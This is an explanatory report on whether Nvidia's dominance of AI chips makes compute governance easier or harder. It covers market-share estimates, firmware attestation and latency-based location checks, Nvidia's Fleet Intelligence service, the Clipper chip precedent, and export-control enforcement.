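# Whether a single dominant AI chip vendor makes compute governance easier or harder

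## How much of the AI chip market does Nvidia hold, and what do governments ask of chipmakers?

"Compute" means computing power, and compute governance means using control over AI chips to see, limit or direct how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Since October 2022, for example, the United States has restricted the sale of the most capable AI chips to China, and several governments fund computing capacity for researchers outside the big technology companies. Most of the chips involved come from one American company, Nvidia.

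People who write about AI policy disagree over whether a single dominant chip supplier makes compute governance easier. Some argue that it gives a government one convenient place to apply its rules, while others argue that it ends up strong enough to block or bend them. Both sides assume that Nvidia dominates the market. It does so overwhelmingly under some definitions of the market, but under others it has about half and is losing share.

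### How a chip reaches its user

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the calculations of AI models, above all huge numbers of multiplications done in parallel. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), as are those of AMD, its closest GPU rival. Google and Amazon design custom chips, meaning accelerators mainly for their own data centres. Google's are called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon's main line is called Trainium. Huawei is the leading designer in China.

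Nvidia designs the B200, a flagship chip of its Blackwell generation, and writes its firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs it. Nvidia also writes CUDA, the platform on which developers program the chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes most of Nvidia's processors, and SK Hynix of South Korea is the main supplier of the fast memory that sits beside them, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Much of what outsiders know about quantities and prices comes from *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates that the research organisation Epoch AI pieces together from company accounts, analysts and the press. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had announced a price of $30,000 to $40,000.

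Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, or the cloud companies themselves, then assemble the chips into servers. The most common Blackwell product is a rack of 72 GPUs, which analysts estimate costs between $2.6 million and $3.5 million. Nvidia often sells through these server makers and other distributors, so it does not always deal directly with the firm that will run the chip. That firm is usually a cloud company, either a hyperscaler (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle) or a neocloud, a smaller company that specialises in renting out accelerators. The AI developer at the end of this chain may own no chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts.

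Fewer companies handle a TPU. Google sets the architecture, and the American chip company Broadcom turns it into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. A seventh-generation TPU costs Google about $12,000. Google puts the chips in its own data centres, to use or to rent out. TSMC therefore manufactures for both Nvidia and the rival most likely to displace it, so manufacturing is concentrated in fewer companies than design.

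### Why chips, and what governments do with them

The standard account of why a government might regulate AI through its hardware is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Anyone with a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, but chips are physical goods, and the paper lists four properties that make them governable. They are detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. They are excludable, because a seller or a state can withhold them from a particular buyer. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up how many operations per second each performs. Finally, their supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating design, fabrication and the making of the lithography machines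 that print the finest circuits.

Because compute can be measured, lawmakers can write numerical thresholds into rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other laws still use such thresholds. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

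Three of the four properties don't depend on Nvidia's market share. Chips would be just as bulky, countable and easy to withhold if ten companies sold them in equal amounts. Only the fourth, the concentrated supply chain, depends on the structure of the industry, and the vendor is one of several narrow stages in that chain. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a shorter version of the argument by three of the same authors, treats concentration as strengthening detectability and excludability. On that reading, a dominant vendor makes compute easier to govern, but governments could still govern compute without one.

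Sastry and colleagues divide the uses of this control into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building what, for instance through an international register of chips or reports from cloud companies on their largest customers. Allocation means changing who gets compute, either through subsidies, such as the public computing resources that the United States and Britain have set up for academics, or through denial, such as export controls. Enforcement means making sure rules are followed, and the paper's examples of it are more speculative. One is a chip that can connect at high speed to only a limited number of others, which would prevent anyone from linking enough of them for a large training run. Another is a requirement that several parties give cryptographic consent before a risky training run can start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one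 person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these ideas are desirable.

Washington has mostly asked chipmakers not to ship chips above a certain performance to certain destinations without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. Other duties fall on other companies, such as the developers and cluster owners that the 2023 order addressed. A newer BIS rule extends the licence requirement to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and requires data centres to declare who rents their computing power, according to *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, published by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 on 1 December 2026. Requiring a mechanism inside the chip would be a different kind of request, because the vendor would have to build it and keep it working for years after the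 sale.

Compute governance also has limits that no vendor can remove. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and some capable models need little. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. A rule strict enough to cover dangerous models of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

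### The chokepoint argument and the capture argument

The chokepoint argument is that a dominant vendor makes compute governance easier to administer. A regulator who wants to trace chips, restrict their sale or build a check into their firmware needs a company to carry out the work. If one vendor designs most accelerators, the regulator has one set of sales records to examine and one engineering team to instruct, and buyers cannot easily switch to a laxer vendor. With a dozen vendors, the regulator has to negotiate each new requirement a dozen times, and the slowest negotiation determines when it applies across the market. The strength of the argument depends on how much of the compute that matters comes from the dominant vendor, and on whether that vendor complies.

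The capture argument begins with that second condition. Heim and colleagues warn that concentrated compute may lead companies to attempt regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. Sastry and colleagues record the same worry among critics of licensing schemes. With a dominant vendor, the worry is that the government depends on the company for technical knowledge, the wider economy depends on its products, and the company has both the money and the motive to press for rules that protect its sales. Even without a legal right to refuse a rule, such a vendor would hold a veto in practice if it could delay the rule or design around it until it had no effect. The argument depends on the vendor being hard to replace, since a company whose customers could leave within months would have little leverage.

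### How dominant is Nvidia?

The highest estimates of Nvidia's market share are around 90%. *Nvidia's Investment Boom*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies corporate power, cites estimates that in 2026 Nvidia still has more than 90% of the market for discrete data-centre GPUs (stand-alone graphics processors for servers). It also reports that the European Commission, when examining Nvidia's purchases of Mellanox and Run:ai, found shares of 80 to 90% or more over a long period. Marketplace's *Nvidia's leadership shakeup could cost the company's chip dominance* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the chips used for AI at 70 to 90% and says it has slipped in the last year or so.

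Epoch AI's estimate is much lower. For chips shipped between April and June 2026, it gives Nvidia 62.5% of the computing power, Google 25.4%, Amazon 4.6%, AMD 4.1% and Huawei 3.2%, as Hindustan Times reports. Nearly the whole gap between the two estimates comes from whether one counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Among GPUs from American companies, Nvidia's share in Epoch's data is 94% (62.5 points to AMD's 4.1).

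Economists put two products in the same market if buyers would readily switch between them, and the evidence on whether AI chip buyers would do so is mixed. Code that developers write for Nvidia's CUDA platform does not run directly on other companies' chips. Anna Wu, an investment strategist whom Hindustan Times cites, says that TPUs cannot replace GPUs across the board and that moving work away from Nvidia is slow and costly. But Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses four kinds of chip, including TPUs and Trainium. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports on a JPMorgan study in which one AI developer said that getting a model to run on AMD's GPUs used to take six to twelve months and now takes three days, because newer AI models do the engineering. This is only one developer's claim, and AMD's chips are the most similar to Nvidia's, but if it holds more widely,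 it weakens the case for treating GPUs as a separate market.

Market share also depends on the unit of measurement. Epoch AI converts every chip into "H100 equivalents" by comparing its peak 8-bit operations per second with those of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3. DIGITIMES, the Taiwanese research firm behind the figures in 聯合新聞網, counts individual chips, which favours vendors that sell many smaller ones. JPMorgan looked at agreements for future computing capacity with leading AI developers. Measuring by revenue favours Nvidia, because it earns gross margins above 70%, while Google buys chips of its own design from a contractor.

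| What is counted | Period | Nvidia's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete data-centre GPUs | 2026 | over 90% | SOMO |
| Combined revenue of Nvidia (data centres), Broadcom (AI chips) and AMD (data centres) | latest quarters, ending July to September 2026 | about 78%, by arithmetic | Hindustan Times |
| Peak computing power, all sales to date | end of 2025 | about 65% | Epoch AI |
| Peak computing power, new shipments | April to June 2026 | 62.5% | Hindustan Times |
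| Number of accelerators shipped | 2026 | about 49%, by arithmetic | 聯合新聞網 |
| Future computing agreements with leading AI developers | late 2026 | 39% | NDTV Profit |
| Number of accelerators shipped, forecast | 2027 | 33.1% | 聯合新聞網 |

Nvidia's Blackwell families alone made up 73% of the world's AI chip capacity in mid-2026 when Epoch AI measured it by how many AI agents the chips could serve at once, compared with 50% when measured by peak operations. Serving agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. The figures appear in a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), which adds that one of the chips delivered only about half of its calculated throughput in a test with a real model.

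These figures are estimates, and some are rough. Most of Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips span a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It is most confident about Nvidia, which discloses the most, and least confident about Amazon. It first estimated the stock of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, then cut the figure to 1.4 million when Amazon published a total. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's.

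The two arguments rest on different rows of the table. Export licences apply to chips that cross a border as goods, and Nvidia makes about 90% of the chips in that trade. The TPUs in Google's own buildings are mostly outside it, although the investor Tomasz Tunguz notes that Google delivered its first TPU systems to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026. A firmware check meant to cover AI development everywhere would have to reach beyond Nvidia, because more than a third of new computing power runs on firmware that Nvidia does not write. The capture argument uses the higher figure, since a company's leverage comes from customers who have no other supplier.

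### Sales, stock and the direction of change

A vendor's share of this year's sales can differ from its share of the chips already in service, which a rule covering only new chips will reach slowly or never. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia accounted for about 65% of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025, and Google for about 18%. In the last quarter of that year, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, which uses Epoch-style H100 equivalents, Nvidia shipped 65.5% and Google nearly 22% (976,000 of roughly 4.5 million units). If Google's share of new sales stays above its share of the existing stock, its share of the stock will rise.

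Nvidia's share in Epoch AI's series falls from 100% in early 2022 to 65%, partly because the database covers Nvidia from 2022, Google only from 2023 and everyone else from 2024. The figures since the start of 2025 are a better guide, and they show Nvidia at 58% or more in every quarter.

Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the capacity is less than a year old. A requirement on all new Nvidia chips would therefore cover most of Nvidia's installed computing power within about a year, if growth continued at that pace. Likewise, a vendor that lost its lead in sales would soon lose its lead in installed computing power.

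Nvidia's share may be falling. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If every other vendor had shipped the same amount as in the spring, Google's share of new computing power would have risen to about 40% and Nvidia's would have fallen to about 50%. The actual shift was smaller because other vendors' shipments will have grown too. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Even so, Nvidia's share is probably already below the 62.5% it held in the spring.

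### A concentration index

Competition authorities have a standard way to put a number on all this. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. The US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. For April to June 2026 Epoch AI's shares give

62.5² + 25.4² + 4.6² + 4.1² + 3.2² = 3,906 + 645 + 21 + 17 + 10 ≈ 4,600.

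Nvidia's 65% and Google's 18% of the stock at the end of 2025 contribute 4,549 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared market shares. Amazon, AMD and Huawei hold the remaining 17%, which adds about 96 points if they split it evenly and 289 if one of them holds it all. The total is therefore between about 4,650 and 4,840, more than two and a half times the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. The market would still be above the threshold on the DIGITIMES forecast for 2027, which gives Nvidia 33%, Google more than 8 million of 26 million chips and Amazon more than 3 million. Those three firms alone would contribute at least about 2,170 points.

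The index is a poor test of this question, though. Two vendors with half the market each would score 5,000, more than today's figure, but neither could write the firmware for the whole market or threaten to leave customers with no alternative. The index does show that governments will be dealing with a small group of chip designers for some time, whoever leads it.

### Who owns the chips

The buyers are concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google owned the most because of its TPUs. Microsoft was the largest buyer of Nvidia's chips, accounting for about 21% of the company's data-centre revenue in 2025. Epoch AI puts Meta at about 13%, Amazon and Google at about 9% each, and Oracle a little below that.

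AI developers don't always own the chips they use. One Epoch AI analyst's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. A regulator who wanted to know what the leading independent developers were training would find much of the answer in the records of the companies that rent chips to them.

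The hyperscalers' share of the total is growing, but Nvidia reported that its growth in the quarter to January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the big five, whose share of its data-centre revenue had slipped to just over half. Custom chips explain at least some of the difference. Epoch AI's ownership figures assign every TPU and Trainium chip to the hyperscaler that designed it, so these chips add to the hyperscalers' total but not to Nvidia's revenue.

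## Is it easier to build controls into chips when one company writes the firmware?

Nvidia's chips reject firmware that Nvidia has not signed, so only Nvidia can change how they behave at the lowest level, no matter who owns them. A government that wants chips to help enforce a rule, for example by proving which country they are in, needs a hardware-enabled mechanism. This is a function in the chip, its firmware or its server that helps check or enforce a rule about the chip's location or use. If one company writes the firmware for most of the world's new AI chips, a single engineering team can put that mechanism into all of those chips.

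In 2024, when "hardware-based remote enforcement" was mostly an idea, Sastry and colleagues listed it as a way to use compute to govern AI. Many of the parts already existed because companies that rent computing power want proof that nobody has tampered with the machines and that the cloud company cannot read their data. Nvidia sells that assurance as "confidential computing", and a regulator could use the same parts.

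### The parts a control needs

For example, a rule might require a particular chip to stay in Singapore. An inspector in Washington cannot see the chip and has only messages received over the internet, so the inspector needs some way to know that they come from that chip and are true.

The chip therefore needs a private key to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key. The manufacturer installs a private key in each chip, designed never to leave it, and issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine product. The certificates can be traced back to a master key, called the root of trust, which the manufacturer guards. Nvidia's current data-centre GPUs carry such certificates, according to a technical post it published in May 2026. A later update cannot properly supply the private key, because anyone who installed it after the sale could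 also keep a copy.

The firmware has to be genuine too, or the owner could load a version that signs false answers. Chips guard against this by checking the firmware's signature before running it. Nvidia has required its own signature on important parts of its GPU firmware since about 2014. This has annoyed the volunteers who write open-source Linux drivers for its graphics cards, because they can't replace the signed firmware and have had to wait for Nvidia to release it.

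Attestation combines the key and the firmware check. The chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of its firmware and settings, and signs the fingerprint with its private key. If anyone alters the firmware, the fingerprint changes. The chip also signs a random number from the inspector's request, so nobody can reuse an old answer. Nvidia's monitoring service supports attestation on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but not on Hopper, the H100's generation. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) describes Blackwell's attestation functions as "expanded", which implies that Hopper has a more limited form.

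Nvidia checks a chip's answer on a server it calls the Remote Attestation Service. Each time Nvidia builds a new version of the firmware, it also generates a file of expected fingerprints. The server compares the chip's answer with that file and returns a pass or a fail.

Finally, the vendor needs a way to update chips it has already sold. Nvidia publishes firmware updates, but the owner decides whether to install them. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, so some Hopper chips from 2023 may still be working in 2029. An owner who gains nothing from a new location check has good reason to keep the old firmware, unless the update is the only way to get something the owner wants, such as support for new software.

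Nvidia's newest chips therefore have nearly everything that a check requires, but nothing happens when a chip fails the check. Researchers have proposed that chips should need a fresh signed permit after a set period or a set amount of work, and that the firmware should slow or stop any chip without one. By its own account, Nvidia has not built such a system. When it announced its monitoring software in December 2025, it said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. It could probably build a permit system from the existing parts. It is harder to say whether the system would hold up against an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time, or whether anyone should have the power to switch off another country's data centres.

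### Finding a chip by how fast it replies

A signed answer identifies the chip but says nothing about where it is. The time the answer takes to arrive does. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, and since the request has to go out and the answer has to come back,

greatest possible distance = reply time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2.

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and receives the signed answer 5 milliseconds later. In that time a signal can travel at most 1,000 km through fibre, so the chip is at most 500 km away. That rules out China, since even Hainan, the island province in the far south, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and an answer from there would take about 20 milliseconds. A link faster than fibre would not change this, because even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be at most 750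 km away.

A fast answer can show that a chip is nearby, but a slow answer proves very little. Cable detours, router queues and the time the chip needs to compute its signature all make it look farther away than it is. None of these delays can make it look nearer, provided its private key has stayed inside it. A chip in Singapore on a congested network might take 30 milliseconds to answer, and so might a chip in Guangzhou. An inspector who treated every slow answer as a violation would accuse many honest owners. A more sensible rule would require one fast answer from each chip every so often, say once a week, and ignore the slow ones.

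The method is also coarse. A circle of 500 km around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra, so the test cannot tell Singapore from Malaysia or Indonesia. That matters little under the current American rule, which sets the same licence requirement for all three, but it would matter if a rule treated them differently. Near the Chinese border, the chip has much less time to answer. Bangkok is a little over 800 km from the nearest point in China, so a server there would need an answer within about 8 milliseconds. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the border, which leaves 1.4 milliseconds, and the signature alone could take much of that. An inspector there would need a server very close to the chips, or would have to check them in person.

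Nvidia has built software that estimates a chip's location. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, describes a feature that Nvidia had shown privately but not yet released. Customers could choose to install the software, which would estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said it would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. Those services usually identify the right country but are less reliable about the city, which would be accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China.

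A dominant vendor helps because one network of servers can serve every chip it sells. But servers are cheap compared with chips, and a government could run its own. It would still need the vendor to make the chips respond to those servers.

### One design for millions of chips

Most of the cost of a control goes to designing it, having outside experts audit it, and fixing it for years, and this cost is the same however many chips the control goes into. Suppose, for illustration, that it is $200 million. Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, so the control would cost it about $29 a chip. The Hopper chips among them sold for an average of about $25,000, according to figures from Jensen Huang that Epoch AI cites. For a start-up that sold 100,000 chips, the same control would cost $2,000 a chip.

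Fixed costs favour one vendor over many small ones, but hardly favour one vendor over three big ones. Epoch AI counts about 1.4 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so by the same arithmetic the controls would cost Amazon around $140 per chip. Google's cost per chip would be of the same order. The companies most likely to take business from Nvidia are large enough to pay for their own controls without much trouble.

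Security audits are limited more by experts' time than by money. They need people who understand chip security to read the design and try to break it, and governments employ few of them. With a single design, these experts can concentrate on one target. For example, the H100 was validated under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, by Corsec, the consultancy that Nvidia worked with, reports the result as Level 2 out of four. That one certificate covers a model that made up a large part of Nvidia's 4 million Hopper sales. With five vendors of similar size, covering the same number of chips would have taken five evaluations, unless the vendors had agreed on a common security standard.

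However, Level 2 also shows that an ordinary audit falls far short of what is needed to enforce export controls. It broadly requires that physical tampering leave visible traces, and only the higher levels require the product to resist or react to tampering. Visible traces are useful to a bank that wants to know if a thief has opened its equipment. They are much less useful for an export control, which has to keep working even when the chip's owner wants it to fail, because an inspector may never see the chip again.

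The other advantage is speed, because capacity grows so fast that a function Nvidia put into one new generation would soon be in most of its installed computing power. With several vendors, each would add the function only when its next design was ready.

### One flaw for millions of chips

The same uniformity means that a design mistake affects every chip. In February 2021 Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia chose to add the limiter to keep cards available for gamers during a shortage, and described it as a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware. Within weeks, Nvidia itself released a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. The company said it had included internal development code by accident. Nobody had attacked the limiter, but because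 every card used the same software, one careless release affected all of them.

A stolen key would be worse. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and took data including two certificates Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Other criminals then used them to pass off malware as Nvidia's. The certificates covered Windows programs and drivers, and did not unlock the firmware of data-centre chips, but the theft shows that a company can lose the secrets its customers' trust depends on. The group also demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limiter from its cards.

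Suppose that any vendor's control has a 10% chance of failing badly in a given year. With a single vendor, there is a 10% chance that the control fails on every chip. With five vendors of equal size whose controls fail independently, the chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

For a location check, the second figure matters more. A smuggler needs only one type of chip that does the job and cannot give a reliable location, and five vendors give the smuggler five chances to find it, so one well-made design is better. For a remote shut-off, several vendors are better. The danger is that an attacker, or a government that customers distrust, switches off data centres in bulk, and with five vendors any single failure exposes a fifth of the chips instead of all of them. Real failures are less independent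 than this, since vendors copy each other's designs and buy some of the same components. The 10% figure also would not apply to every vendor. The biggest vendor can probably afford the best security team, but attackers also want its keys the most.

Nvidia has used the danger of shared flaws to argue against controls in general. In late July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over claims that the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor. Nvidia answered within days that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", saying that such features would give hackers a way in and create other vulnerabilities, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports. This is a good argument against a shut-off but a much weaker one against a location check, because an attacker who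 defeated the check could at worst make a chip appear to be somewhere else, without stopping it from working. Nvidia also aimed much of its criticism at secret backdoors, while a regulator could publish the design of its mechanism and invite outsiders to look for mistakes. Some of the risk exists even without a government control, because anyone who stole the keys that sign Nvidia's firmware could write firmware that the chips accept.

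A single vendor can at least fix a shared flaw with one update. In 2017, for example, researchers found that a widely used software library from the German chipmaker Infineon generated weak cryptographic keys, and about 760,000 Estonian identity cards depended on it. Estonia suspended the cards' certificates that November, and holders could renew them over the internet or at a government office. The government could fix so many cards quickly because it had one design to fix and had planned for remote updates. Cardholders also wanted their cards to work again. The owner of a smuggled chip would not want to install an update that repairs a control, so the update would tend to miss the chips that most need it.

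### Fleet Intelligence

In late 2025 Nvidia turned some of these parts into a product. Reuters revealed the location feature on 10 December, and Nvidia announced its monitoring software the next day. The company presented it mainly as a way for data-centre operators to spot overheating, power spikes and failing components in their GPUs. Customers would choose whether to install it, and it could report on a GPU but not change anything on it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that smugglers would not volunteer to install it. Even if Nvidia did find one of its GPUs in China this way, it could not switch the chip off, although it might be able to work out how the chip had got there.

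Nvidia made the service, by then called Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free in May 2026. In early November, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, who get preferred access to its most sought-after chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits.

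Nvidia made the announcement the day before Huang was due to answer closed-door questions from members of Congress about how its advanced chips had reached China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the announcement marked a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Congress had been considering the Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill that would make location verification compulsory, but Nvidia imposed its requirement as a condition of doing business, without a statute requiring it.

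A small program called an agent runs on each server and sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what it gathers, including each GPU's serial number, model and firmware version, the server's private and public internet addresses, and ongoing readings of temperature, memory errors and clock speeds. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also runs the attestation check daily or on demand. Nvidia has published the agent's source code under an open licence, so customers can see exactly what it sends, but they can't inspect the code of the firmware or of the server that decides whether a chip passes.

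Location is the least clear part, even though it is the part that matters for smuggling. Nvidia's list of machine data includes neither a location nor a reply time. A public internet address shows roughly where a server connects to the network, which may not be where the server is. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, customers sort their machines into "compute zones", groups of machines in similar places such as a data centre or a country. A new machine is "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in a zone, so the location on the dashboard is at least partly what the customer has entered. Nvidia may well use the timing method too, but it has not said publicly how it will establish location for an audit, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) also notes.

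The cryptography can show that a chip is a genuine Blackwell GPU running unaltered firmware, which few people doubted, but the evidence for its location may be an internet address and a label. The label is still useful because a company that knowingly gave BIS a false location would be taking a legal risk, and an inspector can visit the stated location. Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

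It is also unclear who besides the customer sees the data. The customer sees everything on a dashboard and can download the inventory as a spreadsheet. The service keeps the data for a year by default, but the customer can change that period. The data sits on Nvidia's cloud service, but Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. Nvidia's wording suggests that customers will use the tool to prove their case to BIS in an audit. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* describes a different arrangement, in which Nvidia itself verifies the chips during BIS inspections. The difference matters because under the first arrangement the company being inspected prepares its own evidence.

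Nvidia's statement on Fleet Intelligence gives no start date and does not define a neocloud. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* describes the requirement as covering only "some" overseas providers. TechRadar notes that there are no enforcement procedures and no penalty for companies that fail to comply. Nvidia has also not explained whether providers must enrol GPUs that they already own, or what happens when a GPU stops reporting. That last omission is probably the most important, because a chip smuggled to Shenzhen would stop reporting, and the system would catch it only if somebody had a list of every chip that should be reporting and checked for missing ones. Nvidia could draw up this list more easily than anyone else because it knows the serial numbers of the chips it has made, but many of them go through server makers and distributors before they reach a cloud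 company.

The service is still small. Nvidia said in its statement that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI estimates from Huang's figures that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. (Huang gave 6 million for Blackwell because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) On those figures, the service covers about 1.4% of the GPUs. Epoch AI's independent model gives a total of about 6.8 million, which barely changes the share. The true share must be lower, since Nvidia has shipped many more GPUs since October 2025. Even if all 7 million were enrolled, the service would still provide no attestation for the 4 million Hoppers.

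The requirement is only days old, and it does not need to reach every GPU. Microsoft and Google are unlikely to ship their chips to China in secret, and smaller foreign cloud companies are the more plausible route. Enrolling GPUs that are unlikely to be smuggled would not help, however, and at least one early user, Lambda, is an American company that the requirement doesn't cover. A much better measure would be how many GPUs the non-US neoclouds have and how many of those are enrolled, but Nvidia has not published these numbers.

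Knowing exactly where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. A company in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet without importing anything. The BIS rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 address this by imposing duties on the cloud provider, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide. The agent's published machine data does not identify the provider's customers. A chip could in principle report more about its workloads, and Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to monitor workloads while protecting privacy. But this would be far more intrusive than a location check, and most cloud customers would presumably resist it.

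### The Clipper chip

Buyers have resisted controls in chips before, and in that case the vendor's cooperation did not help. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the National Security Agency had designed. Each chip had its own key, and the government was to hold a copy, split in half between two agencies. Police with a warrant could obtain both halves and listen to the call.

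The government approached AT&T before the announcement. AT&T had been preparing a device that plugged into an ordinary phone and encrypted calls with a method the government held no keys to. It agreed to use Clipper instead, and the Justice Department ordered several thousand units. Under the chokepoint argument, this was a good start, because the government had designed the mechanism, a famous vendor was willing to build it in, and the first large order was guaranteed.

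The US government was the only significant customer for devices with the Clipper chip. The standard was voluntary, and a company that worried about eavesdroppers could buy something else or keep using unencrypted phones. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a device whose encryption keys the US government held. In a poll for *Time* and CNN in early 1994, 80% of Americans who had heard the scheme explained opposed it. That year, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories, showed that users could exploit a design flaw to keep the encryption while making the government's access useless. Every chip had the flaw because they all used the same design. The scheme had failed by 1996.

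Vendor consent was therefore not enough in 1993, but Nvidia's customers are in a weaker position than AT&T's were. An AI cloud company cannot operate without accelerators, whereas encrypted telephones were optional for businesses, and Nvidia can offer preferred supply to companies that accept its terms. A location check is also less intrusive than Clipper was, since it reveals where a machine is and not what anyone says on it.

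The early reaction from Nvidia's resellers fits this. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks faced another layer of compliance, and worried that the American rules would end up "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped to get customers approved for GPUs. The prospect of a licence is a much stronger inducement than anything AT&T's customers had. That inducement works on companies that want to keep buying through official channels, but not on buyers who get GPUs through smugglers, because they have no approval to lose.

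## Does one company to deal with make reporting and enforcement easier?

Most enforcement of chip rules still depends on people asking companies for records, ruling on licence applications and visiting warehouses. In May 2025, for instance, American investigators suspected Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of diversion, meaning moving legally sold chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. They asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to a joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

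Megaspeed may have kept buying Nvidia's chips after June, and the US government did not restrict it until November 2026. Supporters of the chokepoint argument would expect enforcement to be faster, with a suspicious buyer losing its supplier within weeks of officials sending one request to one company.

### What a regulator gains

BIS is small for the job it has. In 2023 it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. An agency of that size saves a lot of effort by having one main company to deal with and hold responsible. Its licensing staff can get to know one family of products, and when a rule changes, they can explain it to one legal department.

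Having a single vendor makes chips only a little easier to trace. Every GPU has a maker and a serial number, so if a server turns up in Shenzhen, investigators know which vendor to ask, however many vendors there are. The number of vendors matters when investigators start from a suspicious buyer and want to know everything it has bought. With ten vendors they would have to send ten requests, which is a nuisance but hardly a serious obstacle.

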